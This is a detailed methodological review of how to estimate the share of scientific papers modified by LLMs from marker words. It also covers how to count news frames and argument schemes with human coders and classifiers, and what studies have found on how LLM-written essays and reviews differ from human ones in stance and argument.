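As markers are added, the simple excess rises and then falls, because eventually most human texts contain a marker too. The tighter bound keeps rising towards 50%, because LLM texts without any marker become rare much faster than human texts without one. However, the estimate comes to depend on the few texts that contain no markers, which make up only 6.4% of the corpus when there are 40 markers.

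The markers also have to be common enough to give a high bound. In abstracts from December 2025, the 200 rarest markers together gave a bound of only 11%, lower than the bound from the word "these" alone.

Holzwarth and colleagues start with the 379 style words from the earlier study, group those below a frequency threshold into one set, and calculate the bound. They do this for 19 thresholds, discard sets whose standard error exceeds 2.5 points, and take the highest remaining bound as their estimate of the share. The highest bound usually comes from a set with at least one word in nearly every paper.

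### Papers in PubMed Central

They applied the method to 1,194,287 open-access papers from PubMed Central, a full-text archive of biomedical research. The papers date from 2017 to 2025, and all have an introduction, methods, results and discussion. For full papers, the estimated share was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. In December 2025 it was 89%, with a standard error of three percentage points.

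Longer texts give authors more chances to use an LLM and give the LLM more chances to use a marker. To compare sections fairly, the team also took a random passage of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, from each section. These are the estimates for December 2025:

| Text | Whole section | Passage of 255 words |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
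| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The 89% figure counts every biomedical paper in which an LLM left a trace anywhere, so it does not mean that LLMs wrote 89% of the literature. The estimated share for random passages from the same papers was only 40%. The method also can't distinguish a rewritten paper from a lightly edited one. Wang (2026), in the Chinese news report *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* ("90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance"), quotes Gray making the same complaint about AI detection tools in general. Wang also reports that Kobak at first suspected a mistake in the calculation.

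Holzwarth and colleagues conclude that authors are twice as likely to use an LLM for a Discussion paragraph as for a Methods paragraph. That is plausible, since a discussion involves more free prose, but the comparison assumes that the lower bound is equally tight in both sections. Words like "crucial" and "insights" have little place in a description of tissue preparation, even when an LLM writes it. If LLM passages in the Methods more often lack every marker, the bound falls further below the true share there, and some of the difference between 68% and 32% is an artefact.

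Differences between countries were even larger. For full papers in 2025, the estimate was 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 80% for Taiwan, but 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. It was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for all others.

These estimates use one fixed set of 251 markers. In 2022, 92% of papers from the English-speaking countries already contained at least one of them, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. Holzwarth and colleagues see this as a sign that LLMs have made the two groups' writing more alike.

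It also means that the bound is looser for native speakers. Suppose 3% of LLM-modified papers in both groups contain none of the 251 words. The published (rounded) figures imply that, without LLMs, about 6% of papers from English-speaking countries and 18% of the others would have contained none of them in 2025. Using r = 0.97 instead of 1 raises the estimated shares to roughly 70% and 87%, and the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to about 17. The 3% is a guess. It would be higher for native speakers if they delete words that sound unnatural, and the gap would then shrink further. The two groups probably do differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

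### Is the estimate unbiased?

Holzwarth and colleagues' approach makes no assumptions about which models and prompts authors use, which is an advantage over the mixture method. They describe it more broadly as free of assumptions and call it "unbiased". In statistics, an unbiased estimator equals the truth on average, but this one has at least three sources of bias.

The most predictable problem is that r is less than 1, which makes the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that the bound is tight because q is close to 1 for the chosen set, so r must be too. They are right about r, because q is an average of p and r, and r is the larger of the two. But the bound is tight only if 1 − r is also small compared with 1 − p. With the 251 markers, q was 95% for the whole corpus in 2025 and the bound was 68%, which implies an expected frequency p of about 84%. If r was 97%, the true share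 was about 84%, and if r was 95%, it was 100%. The best set gave 77% for the same papers and year, so the 68% bound was too low.

Pooling more words won't always fix this. In the invented example above, suppose that half of the LLM-modified texts were edited so lightly that they contain markers no more often than human texts do. The bound then approaches 25% instead of 50%, however many words the set contains. If such texts don't count as LLM-modified, the method has no clear definition of what it is estimating.

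Errors in the projection can raise or lower the estimate, and their effect grows with p. If 90% of human papers in 2025 would have contained one of the 251 markers, instead of the projected 84%, the estimate would fall from 68% to 50%. People might have started imitating or avoiding LLM words, or changed their word choice for reasons unrelated to LLMs. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating a straight line from 2018–2022 becomes less reliable every year, but believe that these changes in human writing are smaller and slower than the direct effect of LLMs.

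telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, quotes a preprint on astronomy papers that puts the difficulty well. The frequency that words would have had without LLMs "stopped being observable in November 2022", so only a model can supply it. Having hundreds of thousands of papers doesn't help with that.

The 379 markers were chosen because they rose in 2024, which adds to this problem by favouring words whose use was also rising among human writers. This effect is probably modest. When Kobak and colleagues ran their search on earlier years, they found no word between 2013 and 2019 that exceeded its expected frequency by even one percentage point. However, a set of several hundred words could still drift by more than any single word does.

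Finally, taking the maximum over 19 thresholds makes the estimate too high. Each bound contains some random error, and the highest bound probably has a positive one. If all 19 bounds had the same true value, independent errors and a standard error of 2.5 points, the maximum would on average be almost five points too high. The actual bias must be much smaller, because the sets overlap heavily and many of the bounds are far below the highest. The team also chose the threshold once, using the data for all of 2025, and kept it for the monthly estimates.

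To check the procedure, Holzwarth and colleagues simulated 100,000 texts from before LLMs and 100,000 from after, with 500 marker words and a known share of LLM-modified text. On average, each marker occurred in about 4% of human texts. Markers were 1.5 to 6 times as common in LLM texts, with the ratio drawn at random for each word.

The estimate was within two points of the truth for every share from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that the maximum does little harm when the expected frequencies are accurate. But the simulation leaves out the other two problems. Human habits stay constant, so there is nothing to project. The markers are also independent, and every LLM text uses them at the raised rate. Under those conditions, if a set occurs in 95% of human texts, fewer than one LLM text in 50,000 lacks it, so the bound almost equals the share.

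Marker words tend to appear together in real papers. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found a correlation of 0.449 between "underscore" and "pivotal" in papers from 2024, compared with 0.032 in 2022. Some of this correlation would occur even if the words were independent within LLM text, because LLM papers tend to contain both words and human papers tend to contain neither. Some could also come from differences between heavily and lightly edited papers, which the simulation leaves out.

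A placebo test on real text would be more informative. One could fit the trend to an earlier period, run the whole procedure, including the search over thresholds, on papers from just before ChatGPT, and see how far the result is from zero. The low estimates before 2023 in the existing analysis can't serve this purpose, because the team fitted the trend to those years.

### The standard error

The estimate α̂ = (q − p̂)/(1 − p̂) has two sources of random error, the count q and the projection p̂. The usual approximation, called the delta method, multiplies the variance of each by the square of the corresponding derivative. The derivatives are

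∂α̂/∂q = 1/(1 − p̂)

∂α̂/∂p̂ = −(1 − q)/(1 − p̂)²

If the two errors are independent, then

Var(α̂) ≈ Var(q)/(1 − p̂)² + (1 − q)² Var(p̂)/(1 − p̂)⁴

where Var(q) = q(1 − q)/n for n papers, and Var(p̂) comes from the regression. The standard error is the square root of the total.

The preprint by Holzwarth and colleagues gives this formula without squaring the derivatives. That can't be right, because the second derivative is negative and would subtract from the variance, making the estimate more certain when the projection is less certain. This seems to be only a misprint, because they report an estimate of 28% for the United Kingdom with a standard error of seven percentage points. The unsquared formula could give an error that large only with about 140 papers or fewer, but their sample has 64,347 British papers over nine years.

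The correct formula also shows why the British estimate is so imprecise. An error of one percentage point in p̂ changes the estimate for the whole corpus by about two points, but the British one by about ten, because so few British papers lacked a marker to begin with. These standard errors all assume that the trend remained a straight line.

### Other estimates

*The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) measures how often marker words occur in each paper, not only whether they appear. The study covers 7.3 million articles from four publishers and tracks 228 words whose use rose sharply after 2022. It estimates that LLMs influenced 12% of articles in 2023 and 57% in 2025.

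Holzwarth and colleagues describe the method as comparing the distribution of marker rates per 1,000 words before and after 2022 and treating the part that doesn't overlap as the LLM share. They object that this estimate is too low because some human papers use as many markers as some LLM papers. They are right if the later distribution is a mixture of human and LLM papers, because the part that doesn't overlap with the human distribution then equals the true LLM share, α, multiplied by the fraction of the LLM distribution that doesn't overlap with the human one. If a quarter of the LLM distribution overlapped, an estimate of 57% would correspond to a true share of 76%. Like the other methods, this one assumes that people's writing habits have continued as before.

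Holzwarth and colleagues list earlier estimates alongside their own. Those for 2024 show how much the choice of formula matters:

| Method | Texts | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple excess | PubMed abstracts | 13.5% |
| Simple excess | Full papers, one database | 12% |
| Simple excess | Full papers, three databases | 16% |
| Distribution overlap | Full papers, four publishers | 36% |
| Tighter bound with pooling | PubMed Central abstracts | 31% |
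| Tighter bound with pooling | PubMed Central full papers | 52% |

The rise from 13.5% to 31% for abstracts is mostly due to the new formula, but some of it may be due to the different samples. The older figure covers all of PubMed, and the newer one covers only open-access papers with a standard structure. The 22.5% that Liang and colleagues found in computer science abstracts in September 2024 isn't directly comparable with either figure, because it is a share of sentences rather than of abstracts.

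Holzwarth and colleagues also point to surveys as support. In one from mid-2025, over 70% of respondents used LLMs for help with writing, close to the estimate of 77% for full papers that year. The match is worse for 2024, when the estimate for full papers was 52% but only 8% to 40% of researchers, depending on the question and the sample, reported using LLMs for tasks such as editing, translation or drafting. Even close agreement is weak evidence, because surveys count people and the estimates count papers. One co-author's use of an LLM is enough for a paper with five authors to count as LLM-modified, while someone who reports using LLMs may not do so for every paper.

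The figure for doctoral dissertations is lower. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found AI writing in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations from 2026, and in none from before 2023. They seem to have used a commercial detector, which may miss text that an LLM only edited. The right comparison is with the 39% that Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for American papers in 2025, not the 89% for the whole archive.

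## Turning texts into counts of frames and argument schemes

Careful readers often disagree about which frame an article uses. To count frames in a large corpus, researchers write a codebook, have people apply it to a sample of texts, and train or prompt a program to label the rest.

### The codebook and the unit of text

Boydstun and colleagues developed the Policy Frames Codebook by brainstorming a list of categories, trying it on random news stories, blog posts and tweets, then revising it and trying again. To check that the list was complete, they counted how often coders had to use "other". Coders chose "other" as the primary frame for at most 1.5% of stories on any of three issues, although 6% to 10% of stories had at least one passage that a coder labeled "other".

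A codebook can cover nearly everything by using very broad categories, but *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) repeats a criticism that categories such as Economic may not separate the frame from the issue. In a debate about a tobacco tax, for example, almost every text is Economic, whether a person or an LLM wrote it, so the category can't help to estimate the share. A finer codebook could separate "the tax hurts poor smokers" from "the tax pays for hospitals". Boydstun and colleagues let researchers nest such issue-specific frames inside the general ones.

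Argument schemes have the opposite problem, since many of Walton, Reed and Macagno's sixty-five schemes would be too rare to count in a corpus of ordinary size. A researcher would have to merge them or pick a few. The schemes also overlap. The table of organ donation texts lists the surgeon's warning under expert opinion, but the surgeon is warning of a bad consequence, so a coder could reasonably choose either scheme. Coders also have to fill in unstated premises before they name a scheme. The agreement figures below are for frames, so a study of schemes would need to measure its own coder agreement.

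Coders can record whether a frame appears in each passage or anywhere in a document, but a longer document has room for more frames. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* that conference reviews became longer after ChatGPT. A frame could therefore appear in more documents just because they are longer. Cutting all texts to a similar length removes most of this effect.

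### How well people agree

For *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) had 19 undergraduates apply the codebook to thousands of articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 American newspapers. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the share α), which is 1 if coders agree perfectly and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

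Alpha was only 0.08 to 0.23 for the exact passages that coders highlighted. This is a harsh measure because the guidelines barely specified where a passage should begin and end. But coders also disagreed about which frame a passage used. Two coders of the same *Denver Post* editorial agreed exactly on which passages were economic, yet one labelled the opening paragraph Policy Prescription and the other Public Opinion.

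Agreement on the primary frame of a whole article was much higher, and for articles on immigration it rose as the guidelines and training improved. In the last stage, pairs of coders met to settle their disagreements. Card and colleagues tested this by giving the disputed articles to a second pair, and found an alpha of 0.78 between the pairs. That figure is probably too high, because the second pair saw the original choices and the articles on which the first pair had agreed from the start automatically counted as agreement.

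Later projects with other codebooks report moderate agreement. In *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023), four coders answered 13 yes-or-no questions designed to detect five frames, including a moral frame, and reached an alpha of 0.52. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) reports average agreement of 0.49 for English sentences and 0.59 for German ones.

*A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the Russo-Ukrainian War, reports a higher agreement score of 0.71, but this is PABAK, a rescaling of the raw agreement of 85.7% (2 × 0.857 − 1 = 0.71). In about 66% of cases, both coders said that a frame was absent, which is easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, the more usual statistic, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and is roughly 0.64 when the nine frames are pooled.

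### Classifiers and LLM annotators

In 2014, Boydstun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each frame and issue, using only the presence or absence of words in an article. Researchers have since moved to fine-tuned language models such as BERT, and to LLMs prompted with the codebook.

In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared all three approaches on 100 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers had developed seven frames for the topic, such as public health failure and racial disparities. The first author's labels served as the correct answers.

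| Labeller | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Second human coder, first round | 86% | 0.57 |
| Second human coder, second round | 95% | 0.84 |
| Naïve Bayes (word counts) | 83% | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa (a successor to BERT) | 86% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 82% | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 0.63 |

Raw agreement is nearly useless here because the average frame occurred in only 20% of the articles. A program that never marked a frame would have been right 80% of the time, but its kappa would have been zero.

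Claude's kappa ranged from 0.95 for racial disparities to 0.42 for epidemic preparedness. The values for individual frames are imprecise, because some frames were rare. Only 12 of the 100 articles had the racial disparities frame, for example. But the LLMs generally did poorly on the frames on which the two human coders had disagreed in their first round, which suggests that vague definitions were part of the problem. The coders resolved much of their disagreement through discussion. Kunjar and colleagues gave the models human feedback, but this didn't achieve the same result. Newer models may well do better. The human figure of 0.84 may be too high, because the coders seem to have discussed and recoded the same articles.

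Researchers have often counted moral frames with dictionaries of moral keywords instead of a trained classifier. This is easier, but the resulting frame count is really a word count.

### Correcting a frame count for errors

A researcher can subtract a classifier's average errors from a frame count, as with the detector and the 1,000 essays. Suppose a classifier detects an economic frame in 75% of the texts that have one (s), and wrongly reports one in 10% of the texts that don't (f). If 10% of texts are economic, it will mark 16.5% of all texts. (All numbers in the examples from here on are invented unless a source is named.)

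The mixture equation applies again, with the presence of the frame in place of LLM authorship. If q is the true frequency of the frame and q′ the frequency of the label, then

q = (q′ − f) / (s − f)

and (0.165 − 0.10)/0.65 gives back 10%. This is the confusion-matrix correction, also called adjusted classify and count.

The correction is sensitive to errors in s and f, especially for rare frames. If f were really 8%, the estimate would be 13%, and if f were 12%, it would be 7%. Boydstun and colleagues used the correction to track frames by month, estimating s and f from a hand-coded test set. Only about one of their 817 test articles on smoking had a Security and Defense frame, so they could barely estimate how often the classifier would miss it.

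The correction also requires s and f to be the same in the test set and the target corpus. According to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), this holds when the texts within each category stay the same and only the proportions of the categories change.

Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, argue that this assumption is often wrong for frames. It suits a category such as authorship, which exists before the text and shapes how it is written. Coders assign a frame after reading the text, so their response to a given text stays constant. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of economically framed articles about tobacco taxes but only 50% of those about tobacco farmers' jobs. If the share of these articles that are about jobs rises from 50% to 80%, s drops from 70% to 58%,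 even though the coders would label every article as before.

Card and Smith instead recommend averaging a classifier's predicted probabilities, after tuning it so that, for example, about 60% of the texts it gives a 60% probability contain the frame. This avoids the assumption about s and f, but a classifier tuned on human text could still give the wrong probabilities for LLM text.

### Estimating the frequency directly

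Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, estimate the proportion of texts in each category without classifying each text in the target corpus. Suppose "tax" occurs in 40% of the hand-coded economic texts, 5% of the other hand-coded texts, and 12% of the target corpus. Economic texts must then make up (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05), or 20%, of the corpus. The full method uses many combinations of words instead of one. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, notes that standard tools for mixture models can estimate such proportions.

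This method is a poor choice for text that LLMs may have modified, because it assumes that economic texts use words at the same rates in the hand-coded sample and the target corpus. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, 2022) acknowledges that direct estimation can perform poorly when the meaning of language changes between the two. LLMs change the wording even when the frame stays the same. If LLMs wrote the whole corpus and used "tax" in only 25% of economic texts, the word would occur in 9% of all texts, and the method would estimate that 11% of texts are economic instead of 20%.

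### Adding a hand-coded sample

A safer approach is to have coders label a random sample of the target corpus itself. Suppose a program marks 23% of 10,000 essays as economic. Coders then read a random 500 of them and find the frame in 19%, where the program had marked 24%. The program's labels were five points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 18%. In general,

estimate = average machine label in the corpus + average of (coder's label − machine's label) in the sample

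This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. Design-based supervised learning follows the same principle but lets researchers sample some texts more heavily, such as those likely to contain a rare frame. To compensate, it divides each text's correction by the known probability of selecting that text.

Both methods give the right answer on average whatever errors the program makes, as long as the selection is random and one accepts the coders' labels as the truth. But they may not save much work. For example, a program might agree with the coders on 87% of texts, about as often as Claude did in the mpox study, for a frame that occurs in 20% of them. If its errors in the two directions cancel out, the simple formula needs only about a fifth fewer hand-coded texts to match the precision of hand-coding alone. A refined version that gives the machine labels less weight needs about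 a third fewer.

### Why labelling errors need not bias the share

None of these corrections is strictly necessary for estimating α. A program computes its label from the text, so "this classifier marks it as economic" is just as valid a feature as "it contains the word meticulous". If the same labeller reads the human reference, the LLM reference and the target corpus, the mixture equation holds for the labels:

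q′ = (1 − α)p′ + αr′

Here p′ and r′ are the frequencies of the label in human and LLM text, whether or not the label is correct. As with words, the two reference corpora must match the human and LLM text in the target corpus.

With the same s and f in both kinds of text, the gap between the labels is

r′ − p′ = (s − f)(r − p)

Labelling errors therefore shrink the gap and the numerator of the estimate by the same factor. The table shows a corpus with a true share of 30%. As before, the classifier wrongly marks 10% of texts that lack the frame as having it.

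| Feature counted | Human text | LLM text | Corpus | Gap | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frame | 20% | 40% | 26% | 20 points | 30% |
| Label, detects 75% of frames in both kinds of text | 23% | 36% | 26.9% | 13 points | 30% |
| Label, detects 75% in human text and 90% in LLM text | 23% | 42% | 28.7% | 19 points | 30% |

The estimate is right in every row, but a smaller gap makes it less precise. The standard error in the second row is about one and a half times that in the first. Correcting all three frequencies with the same s and f wouldn't restore the precision, because the correction rescales the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the estimate unchanged.

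The labeller does have to stay the same for all three corpora. A company may update its LLM between runs, so it is best to use a single version and prompt. Random variation in the labels is harmless if it is equally likely in every corpus.

Human coders are harder to keep consistent. In the Media Frames Corpus, the average number of frames per article ranged from 2.0 for one coder to 3.7 for another. With fifteen categories, this means the average category appeared in 13% of the first coder's articles and 25% of the second's. The coders read different articles, which may explain some of the difference. But if one person coded the references and another the target corpus, the difference between coders could easily exceed that between human and LLM text. The remedy is to shuffle all the texts together and hide where they came from. Card and colleagues removed the source, author and date from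 each article before coders saw it.

### When wording changes the label

The main danger, shown in the third row of the table, is that the classifier detects the frame better in LLM text, perhaps because LLMs express it in more standard phrases. Part of the 19-point gap then comes from wording. Even if 20% of both human and LLM texts had the frame, the classifier would mark 23% of the human texts and 26% of the LLM texts.

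With enough data, an estimator could recover α from those three points. But it would in effect be a word-based estimator, and the gap would not be evidence that LLMs frame the issue differently. The estimator would also count the LLM-polished text about kidneys, which a frame-based estimator should miss.

This leak is easiest to see in classifiers that use only words. In Boydstun and colleagues' smoking articles, the words that counted most towards an economic frame included "billion", "tax" and "costs". If an LLM changes "people on low pay can't keep up with it" to "it imposes significant costs on low-income smokers", the frame stays the same, but the text now contains "costs", one of the words that count most towards an economic frame.

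Language models that read words in context may also be affected. Abdulhai and colleagues converted the student essays on self-driving cars into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared human revisions with LLM ones. The LLM revisions all moved in a similar direction, into a region that contained no human essays. A frame classifier trained on human text works from similar representations, and its error rates on texts in that region are unknown. *Retain or Reframe?* (2025) reports a frame classifier that generalises from news articles to reader comments, which is encouraging but doesn't show that a classifier would generalise from human text to LLM text.

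An LLM annotator's labels may depend on how explicitly a text makes its points. Kunjar and colleagues told their coders to mark a frame only if it was explicitly present. Under that rule, if polishing turns a hint about cost into a plain statement, the correct label changes too, even though the author's reasoning stays the same.

Wu and colleagues used a design close to the fixed-labeller one. They used one program to tag each sentence in reviews from before and after ChatGPT with the aspect of the paper it discusses, such as originality or clarity. They found more summary and less discussion of originality in reviews that seemed LLM-assisted. The tagger was 92.75% accurate in a human assessment, but this overall figure doesn't show whether it makes the same errors on human and LLM sentences. If it misses originality more often when the wording is polished, some of the apparent decline is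 an artefact.

### Testing for the leak

One can measure the leak by changing the wording of human texts while keeping the frame. An LLM could paraphrase 600 texts written before ChatGPT, with instructions to keep every consideration and add none. The instructions alone aren't enough, as the grammar-only edits to the student essays showed.

Human coders therefore have to label the originals and the paraphrases, shuffled together so that nobody knows which is which and no coder sees both versions of a text. Suppose they find the same frames in 500 of the pairs. The classifier then labels both versions of those 500 texts:

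| | Paraphrase marked economic | Paraphrase not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Original marked economic | 105 | 10 |
| Original not marked | 30 | 355 |

The label changed in 40 pairs, but the net change matters most for the frame count. The classifier marked 115 originals and 135 paraphrases, so paraphrasing alone raised the measured frequency from 23% to 27%. The leak is four points, plus or minus about two and a half. If the labels in the reference corpora differ by 13 points, wording could account for roughly a third of the gap. A leak of zero would be good evidence that the classifier responds to the frame, at least for this LLM and this style of paraphrase.

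The size of the leak depends on the frame, so each frame needs its own test. Having people paraphrase some of the texts is also useful. If their versions raise the frequency as much as the LLM versions do, the classifier is reacting to rewriting in general and not to LLM wording.

Discarding the 100 pairs in which the frame changed could make the leak look too small. The frames that survive paraphrasing are probably the most obvious ones, and a classifier's label is least likely to change on those. Polished wording could also sway the coders, who would then discard some pairs whose frame had not changed. Reporting the result for all 600 pairs as well would show how much discarding pairs affects it.

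If the leak is large, the same LLM could paraphrase every text in both references and the target corpus before the classifier labels it. All the texts would then have LLM wording, and most of the remaining gap between the references should come from the frames. The mixture equation would still hold, because paraphrasing and then labelling is also a fixed procedure. But while paraphrasing human texts, the LLM may add considerations that are common in its own writing, which would shrink the gap that the estimate depends on.

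## How LLM and human texts differ in framing and argument

Frame-based estimates depend on how much human and LLM rates differ, but no published study seems to have measured this difference for a general list of frames, such as the codebook's fifteen, or for Walton's argument schemes. Researchers have compared related features, including stance, types of evidence, the criteria reviewers apply, and the specific arguments essays make.

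### Stance

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it only lightly and 27 used it heavily. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral.

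Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group, in relative terms. The rates appear only in a chart, but they can be roughly estimated from the reported test statistic (t = 2.44, for 71 essays). If the test compared the proportions of neutral essays, about 42% of the control essays and 71% of the heavy users' essays were neutral, a gap of 29 percentage points. These figures are approximate because no whole numbers of essays in groups of this size give exactly 68.9%.

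Random assignment determined who had access to the LLM but not who used it heavily. People without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write. In the extreme case, if only 14% of the light users' essays were neutral, the 55 people with access would have had the same overall rate as the control group, and access would have had no effect. Comparing all 55 with the 45 people in the control group would remove this problem, but the main result compares only the heavy users with the control group. But heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice, which suggests that the model supplied at least some of the neutrality.

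*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap in opinion essays. It used 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* feature Room for Debate, which invited several people to answer the same question in a few hundred words. Five LLMs, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, then answered the same questions. In the 97 debates with two clear sides, 7.2% of human essays and 9.4% of LLM essays were neutral. The type of question probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, since "it depends" is a natural answer to a question about money and happiness but a weak one in a newspaper debate. The two studies also used different models.

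LLMs took a strong position in only 63.4% of their essays, compared with 76.1% for humans. They also supported the proposition more often, in 56.1% of essays compared with 49.7%. When Kim and colleagues asked the models for a varied set of answers, support fell to 49.6%, but the share with a strong position rose only to 66.4%. An LLM assigned these labels too, and it agreed with one of the researchers on only 70% of a sample of 20 essays.

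### Types of argument

In the experiment on money and happiness, GPT-4o also labelled the types of argument in each essay. Heavy users relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience, than people writing alone. Expert opinion is one of Walton's schemes, but "statistical" describes the evidence more than the inference.

The rates again appear only in a chart. If each essay was counted as either containing a type of argument or not, the reported test statistics imply that the LLM and human rates differ by at least 35 percentage points for statistical arguments and at least 15 for expert opinion.

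However, Abdulhai and colleagues told participants not to use the internet or any other source. People writing alone had only the statistics they could remember, while the others could ask a model for some. A columnist with a search engine might cite as many studies as an LLM does. Light users' essays also cited experts, which essays in the control group rarely did. This fits the explanation that access to information mattered, and it is also an example of people putting an LLM's reasons into their own words.

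Human and LLM opinion essays also differ in how concrete their support is. According to Kim and colleagues, human writers named a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, or a specific remedy, such as complex passwords, while LLMs more often wrote that "research indicates" something or recommended an independent institution. An LLM identified these patterns from samples, and the study gives no rates for them.

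The paper reports that a paragraph supporting the main claim was followed by one proposing a solution 29.4% of the time in LLM essays and 12.3% in human ones. In longer essays from the magazine *Boston Review*, the figures were 17.7% and 7.2%. Paragraphs that explain, narrate or describe made up 28.5% of human newspaper essays, but only about 10% of LLM essays when the prompt asked for variety.

LLMs also seem to leave fewer premises unstated. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reconstructs arguments by people and by versions of GPT-5, and reports fewer implicit premises in the LLM arguments. Coders may therefore recognise an argument scheme more easily in LLM text and count it more often there, even if people use it equally often.

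### Main arguments and supporting reasons

The largest measured gaps are in the main arguments. Kim and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash extract the main argument of each essay and judge how much each pair within a debate overlapped. They call an argument unique if it doesn't substantially overlap with any other from the same group, and they compare samples of equal size because an argument is more likely to have a match in a larger group. In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of LLM ones.

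One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human contributors made the same argument. Others wrote about religious purification, how standards of hygiene vary between cultures, or accepting that life is messy.

The labels are fairly reliable here. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time about whether the arguments substantially overlapped. But the comparison exaggerates the difference. Each model answered every question several times, and the researchers used one representative answer per model. Five typical answers will agree more often than five random ones, whereas each person is represented by the only essay they wrote. The newspaper's editors also presumably invited people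 they expected to say different things, so a random sample of readers would have repeated each other more.

The result also depends on the prompt. When the models were asked for varied answers, the share of their main arguments that were unique ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people made, and many of its additional arguments were ones that no contributor raised. Together, the five models covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person made.

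Memorisation of old debates doesn't seem to explain the gap. In six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 or later, 84.0% of human arguments and 35.6% of LLM arguments were unique. This gap is still large, but smaller than in the newspaper debates.

People and LLMs also differ in the reasons they give for the same conclusion. In 16 debates, at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. In those essays, 41.0% of the human supporting reasons and 9.1% of the LLM ones were unique. If only equivalent reasons count as matches, the figures rise to 94.9% and 60.6%, but the gap hardly changes.

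Giving the models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography helped only a little. When one model wrote from the perspectives of different people, 18.4% of its reasons were unique, compared with only 6.8% when five models wrote from the same person's perspective.

In 26 debates, pairs of LLM essays with opposite stances also shared 12.7% of their reasons on average, compared with 6.5% for pairs of human essays. Frames may therefore be less closely tied to stance in LLM text than in human text.

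Nevertheless, people also make most of the arguments that LLMs make. With the plain prompt, 77% of the models' main arguments substantially overlapped with at least one human argument in the same debate. LLMs differ from people mainly in making some human arguments much more often and others much less often, which is the kind of difference that a mixture estimator needs.

### What happens when an LLM edits

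The 86 student essays on self-driving cars offer a closer comparison because both the students and LLMs revised the same drafts. The students wrote the drafts in 2021 and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five different instructions.

The LLM revisions changed the essays far more than the students' own revisions did. For general revisions, the models cut pronoun use by 40% to 60%, while people changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The loss of "I" and "my" fits the shift away from personal experience in the experiment, but a count of pronouns doesn't show which arguments disappeared. The study gives examples of changed conclusions but doesn't report how many essays changed stance or lost a consideration.

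Two of the instructions were less restrictive than they sound. The "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, but didn't ask for minimal changes. The grammar prompt did ask the model to revise the grammar, but in the main analysis the model also received the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence. GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays an average distance of 0.042 on one measure of meaning with those comments, and 0.013 without them. The comments may therefore partly explain why Claude Haiku reversed the student's point about perks and cons. These results are weak evidence about what happens when someone only asks an LLM to fix their grammar.

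### Criteria in peer reviews

Peer reviews are the best source of actual rates. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 ICLR 2026 submissions that had one review the commercial detector Pangram classified as fully human and another it classified as fully LLM-generated. They then had GPT-4o identify up to three main strengths and three main weaknesses in each review, using a fixed list of criteria. Because both reviews discuss the same paper, a difference in topic can't explain the gaps between them.

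Lack of clarity was among the main weaknesses in 13.9% of human reviews and 5.8% of LLM reviews. (The study reports shares of the three available slots, multiplied here by three to give shares of reviews.) Criticism of the writing and presentation appeared in 12.0% of human reviews and 4.1% of LLM reviews. The lower rates for LLMs are plausible, since an LLM has little trouble reading a badly written paper. Concern that results might not generalise was more common in LLM reviews (18.2%) than in human reviews (10.7%).

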